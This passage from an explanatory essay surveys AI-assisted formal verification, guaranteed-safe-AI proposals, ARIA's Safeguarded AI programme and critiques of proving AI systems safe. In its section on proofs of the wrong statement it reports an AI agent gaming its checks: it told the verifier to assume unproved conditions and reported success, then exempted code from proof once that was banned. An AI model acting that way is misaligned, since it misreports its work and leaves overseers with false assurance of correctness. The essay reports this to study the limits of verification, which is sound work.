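The larger programs average only 289 lines, but half of them were still too hard for the best model within its budget. The proofs also apply to an idealised version of each program. Li and Wang replaced rounded decimal arithmetic with exact numbers and let many whole numbers grow without limit, so a proved program could still give a wrong answer on a real computer. Rounding causes the same problem for neural network verifiers.

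In an earlier test, models received only a specification and had to write both the program and the proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports success on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers to fill in many proof steps, which probably explains part of the difference.

### Larger systems

With close human direction, AI agents can verify much larger programs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small operating system (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). The proof runs to about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for every line of xv6. The project took 102 days, which is less than seven person-months even if both researchers worked on it every day. That is far less effort than the seL4 proof took, though the comparison is rough because the two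 teams proved different things.

According to their main theorem, if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. This holds for every order in which eight processor cores, the devices and sudden power failures can interact. The guarantee is a safety property, so a computer that never printed anything would also satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system to confirm that it prints. They also found 11 bugs in xv6 during the work.

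The researchers' expertise still mattered. The two of them designed the method and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

Agents have also taken over much of the modelling that model checking requires. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents read a program, work out what should always be true of it, and write a model for a model checker to search. Complete runs took 1.4 to 9.9 hours, whereas the researchers had previously spent months on such specifications.

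Specula also addresses a weakness of the 1997 study, where researchers relied on judgement to simplify the executive. It runs the real program, records what happens, and checks that the model allows the same sequence of events. When the model checker finds a counterexample, Specula tries to reproduce it in the real program to rule out false alarms. The recorded runs can still miss rare behaviour that the model leaves out.

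Across 48 systems, Specula found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. The researchers had reported 89 to developers, who had confirmed 68. One was a deadlock that had been in a widely used library for at least five years. A thread could wake up and go back to sleep without detecting that work was waiting. A similar mistake stopped the Remote Agent's executive in flight.

Nobody tells the agents what the program is for, so they have to infer its requirements. They cited the code or its comments as evidence for 87% of them, often along with other sources. If the programmers misunderstood the task, a requirement inferred this way could repeat their mistake.

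### Proofs of the wrong statement

As proofs take less work to produce, mistakes in specifications matter more. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified. One encryption component took about six hours of human supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. Philipp estimates a saving of 20 to 40 times, based only on this comparison.

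The verifier approved all 49,280 conditions, yet the software contained defects. In one program for secure connections, the agent had swapped two fields in the formula for an encryption key. No specification covered their order, so the proof succeeded, and the error appeared only when the program exchanged messages with an independently written one.

In another case, the agent could not prove some conditions, so it told the verifier to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent marked sections of code as exempt from proof instead. A proof checker rejects invalid proofs, but an agent that can edit the assumptions or the scope of the proof can pass the check without proving everything it was meant to prove.

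A high verification score can also be poor evidence that programs are correct. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an existing method for generating verified programs and found that the verifier accepted 99.1% of them on one benchmark. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so the verifier had checked properties such as whether the program always finishes, but not whether its answer was right. The method's instructions included no request for postconditions, so the mistake was to treat the score as a measure of correctness.

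A program can meet its postcondition and still be wrong. For example, a specification for finding the largest number in a list might require only that the result not be negative. A program that always returns 0 would meet it, even for the list 5, 3, 7, where the correct answer is 7. In a stricter system that required a postcondition linked to a separate specification, Vempaty and colleagues found that between 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests.

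*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of AI-written specifications, identifies two difficult choices: how strict to make the specification, and which meaning to pick when the English description is ambiguous. Tests and a second AI can expose some errors. But Lahiri points out in *Intent Formalization* (2026) that only the user can make the final judgment on whether a specification is right.

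### Learned systems that write symbolic controllers

Using AI to write proofs helps most when the code is readable and the property to prove is clear. It doesn't make a neural network's weights readable or define "pedestrian" for a car's camera. But a learned system could write the controller as an ordinary program. The robot or spacecraft would then run only that program, which engineers could read, model-check and repair one rule at a time.

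One way to get such a program is to extract it from a trained network, as VIPER does with decision trees. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example, a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted a Python program from the network that did the same job, and a proof in Dafny then showed that the program adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data.

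A language model could also write the controller directly. For the robot near the ledge, the controller could use the exact stopping-distance formula instead of the decision tree's two coarse rules. A proof could then cover every speed, although it would still depend on the braking rate.

A robot with a camera would still need a learned detector to supply quantities such as distance. Reducing some skills to a program may also sacrifice too much performance, as the slower lap times of the extracted racing programs suggest. The recent successes with AI-written proofs involve operating systems, databases and encryption, so they are only indirect evidence about controllers for physical machines.

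### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee about its effects on the world, which is much more than a proof that a program is correct. Producing the guarantee requires three parts, each with a counterpart in the older work.

| Part | Purpose | Older counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the system and its surroundings can behave | The planner's model of the spacecraft; the shield's model of the water tank |
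| Safety specification | States what must or must not happen | Flight rules; formulas in temporal logic |
| Verifier | Shows that the system meets the specification in the world model | Model checkers such as SPIN and PRISM; proof checkers |

The guarantee could set an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than rule harm out entirely. PRISM similarly calculated how often an aircraft with an imperfect sensor would obey a rule.

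The big difference is scope. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. For a water tank, the model needs only the water level and the valve. For an AI that advises millions of people, it might have to include what those people do with the advice.

People could not write such a model by hand, so some researchers hope to learn it from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models that agents refine as they act, with a measured limit on the error in each simplification. But a model can predict well on average and still be wrong in the rare situations that cause accidents. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot show that such a model is safe to use.

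### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build these tools is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. It originally aimed to show that powerful AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build a consensus that such AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks it.

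In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of its Safeguarded AI programme that would have trained specialised AI and moved £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity.

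Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026 in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis. Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and the programme now aims to make society more resilient. The long-term plans still include energy grids and medical devices, some of which would use a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, as in Simplex. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

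According to its current programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million by late 2026. The projects' targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The call for proposals set an eight-week cycle in which a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, independent testers attack it for a week, and the team then reviews the results and picks its next target. ARIA included the attacks because a specification may leave out routes that real attackers could use.

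Cybersecurity is a sensible choice because a computer is much easier to model than a city or a human body. But ARIA estimates that purely technical attacks, the kind the programme addresses, account for only 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The rest comes from attacks that involve, for example, tricking employees or compromising suppliers.

### The case against proving whole systems safe

The best-known critique is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson accepts that formal verification is useful for software but argues that, in the near future, it won't provide strong guarantees against the most serious threats from AI.

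Dickson first argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, where harm happens. Dickson's example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that the code would not fail because of internal bugs, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

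Dickson's essay criticized, among other work, an earlier paper by Steve Omohundro and Tegmark. Omohundro replied in the essay's LessWrong comments that physicists already know the laws governing everyday events. Another commenter objected that engineers rarely calculate from those laws and instead use a different approximation for each job, which they choose through experiments.

A better reply is that the model doesn't have to be exact. Dalrymple and colleagues allow it to overestimate what could happen, as the water-tank shield did by assuming only that inflow stayed within a range. But engineers can still rule out something that later happens, as with the mine pump. Recent progress in AI has done little to remove this problem. While verifying xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in the standard formal model of the processor, though processors are among the easiest physical objects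 to describe precisely.

Dickson also argues that nobody can measure the starting conditions for the most important cases. Scientists at Google needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map about a millionth of a human brain. Verifiers can again use ranges instead of exact values, and many useful properties don't involve brains. But wide ranges can make a calculation useless, as they did even for the small spacecraft-docking problem. AI has not weakened this premise much either, because the missing information has to come from measurements.

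The hardest objection to answer is that many harms are difficult to state formally. To prove that a machine for making DNA can never produce anything harmful, engineers would need to predict the effect of any sequence on the human body. In 2022, the leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same objection and calls such proposals "wildly past the state of the art". Misinformation is difficult in another way, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

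One reader replied that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than the proposals made. Tegmark and Omohundro, for example, had suggested machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which is a much narrower property. Engineers could plausibly prove that a machine rejects every sequence on a list, but the proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

The same difficulty arises in software. A commenter on Dickson's essay asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database through a series of ordinary requests. The specification would have to describe every way other systems can fail. AI can help people draft specifications and look for gaps, but it has not removed this requirement.

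Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are theoretical as well as practical, partly because even simplified forms of an AI checking its own meaning are NP-complete. NP-completeness does not rule out verification in practice, since checking ReLU networks is also NP-complete and current tools still solve many useful cases.

Recent progress has weakened Dickson's prediction about AI itself the most. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but thought it would give major help with the whole process only once it was superintelligent, when it would be too late. Omohundro had cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026, and that forecast was too cautious. Specula also shows that agents can write models and specifications, at least for software. Specula can compare its models with the source code and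 run the program as often as needed, but no such check is available for the effects of a new virus on people.

Dickson's last premise is that a proof may not describe the machine in front of you. Kaashoek and Zeldovich reduced this risk by proving their theorem about the exact bytes that the processor runs, so a faulty compiler can't invalidate it, though a flaw in the chip still could. Somebody using a chatbot over the internet also can't tell whether the company is running the system it verified. Dickson concludes that guarantees would require continuous physical inspection, which AI companies would be unlikely to accept. Nora Ammann lists the problem as unsolved and suggests that methods from cryptography and secure hardware might help.

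Adoption is another obstacle. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verified tools but argues that developers who used only such tools could not compete with developers of general AI. Tegmark would address this by making the most capable AI illegal unless it comes with quantitative safety bounds. Governments would then have to agree on what counts as an adequate bound, and the Safeguarded AI programme has stopped relying on a similar agreement.
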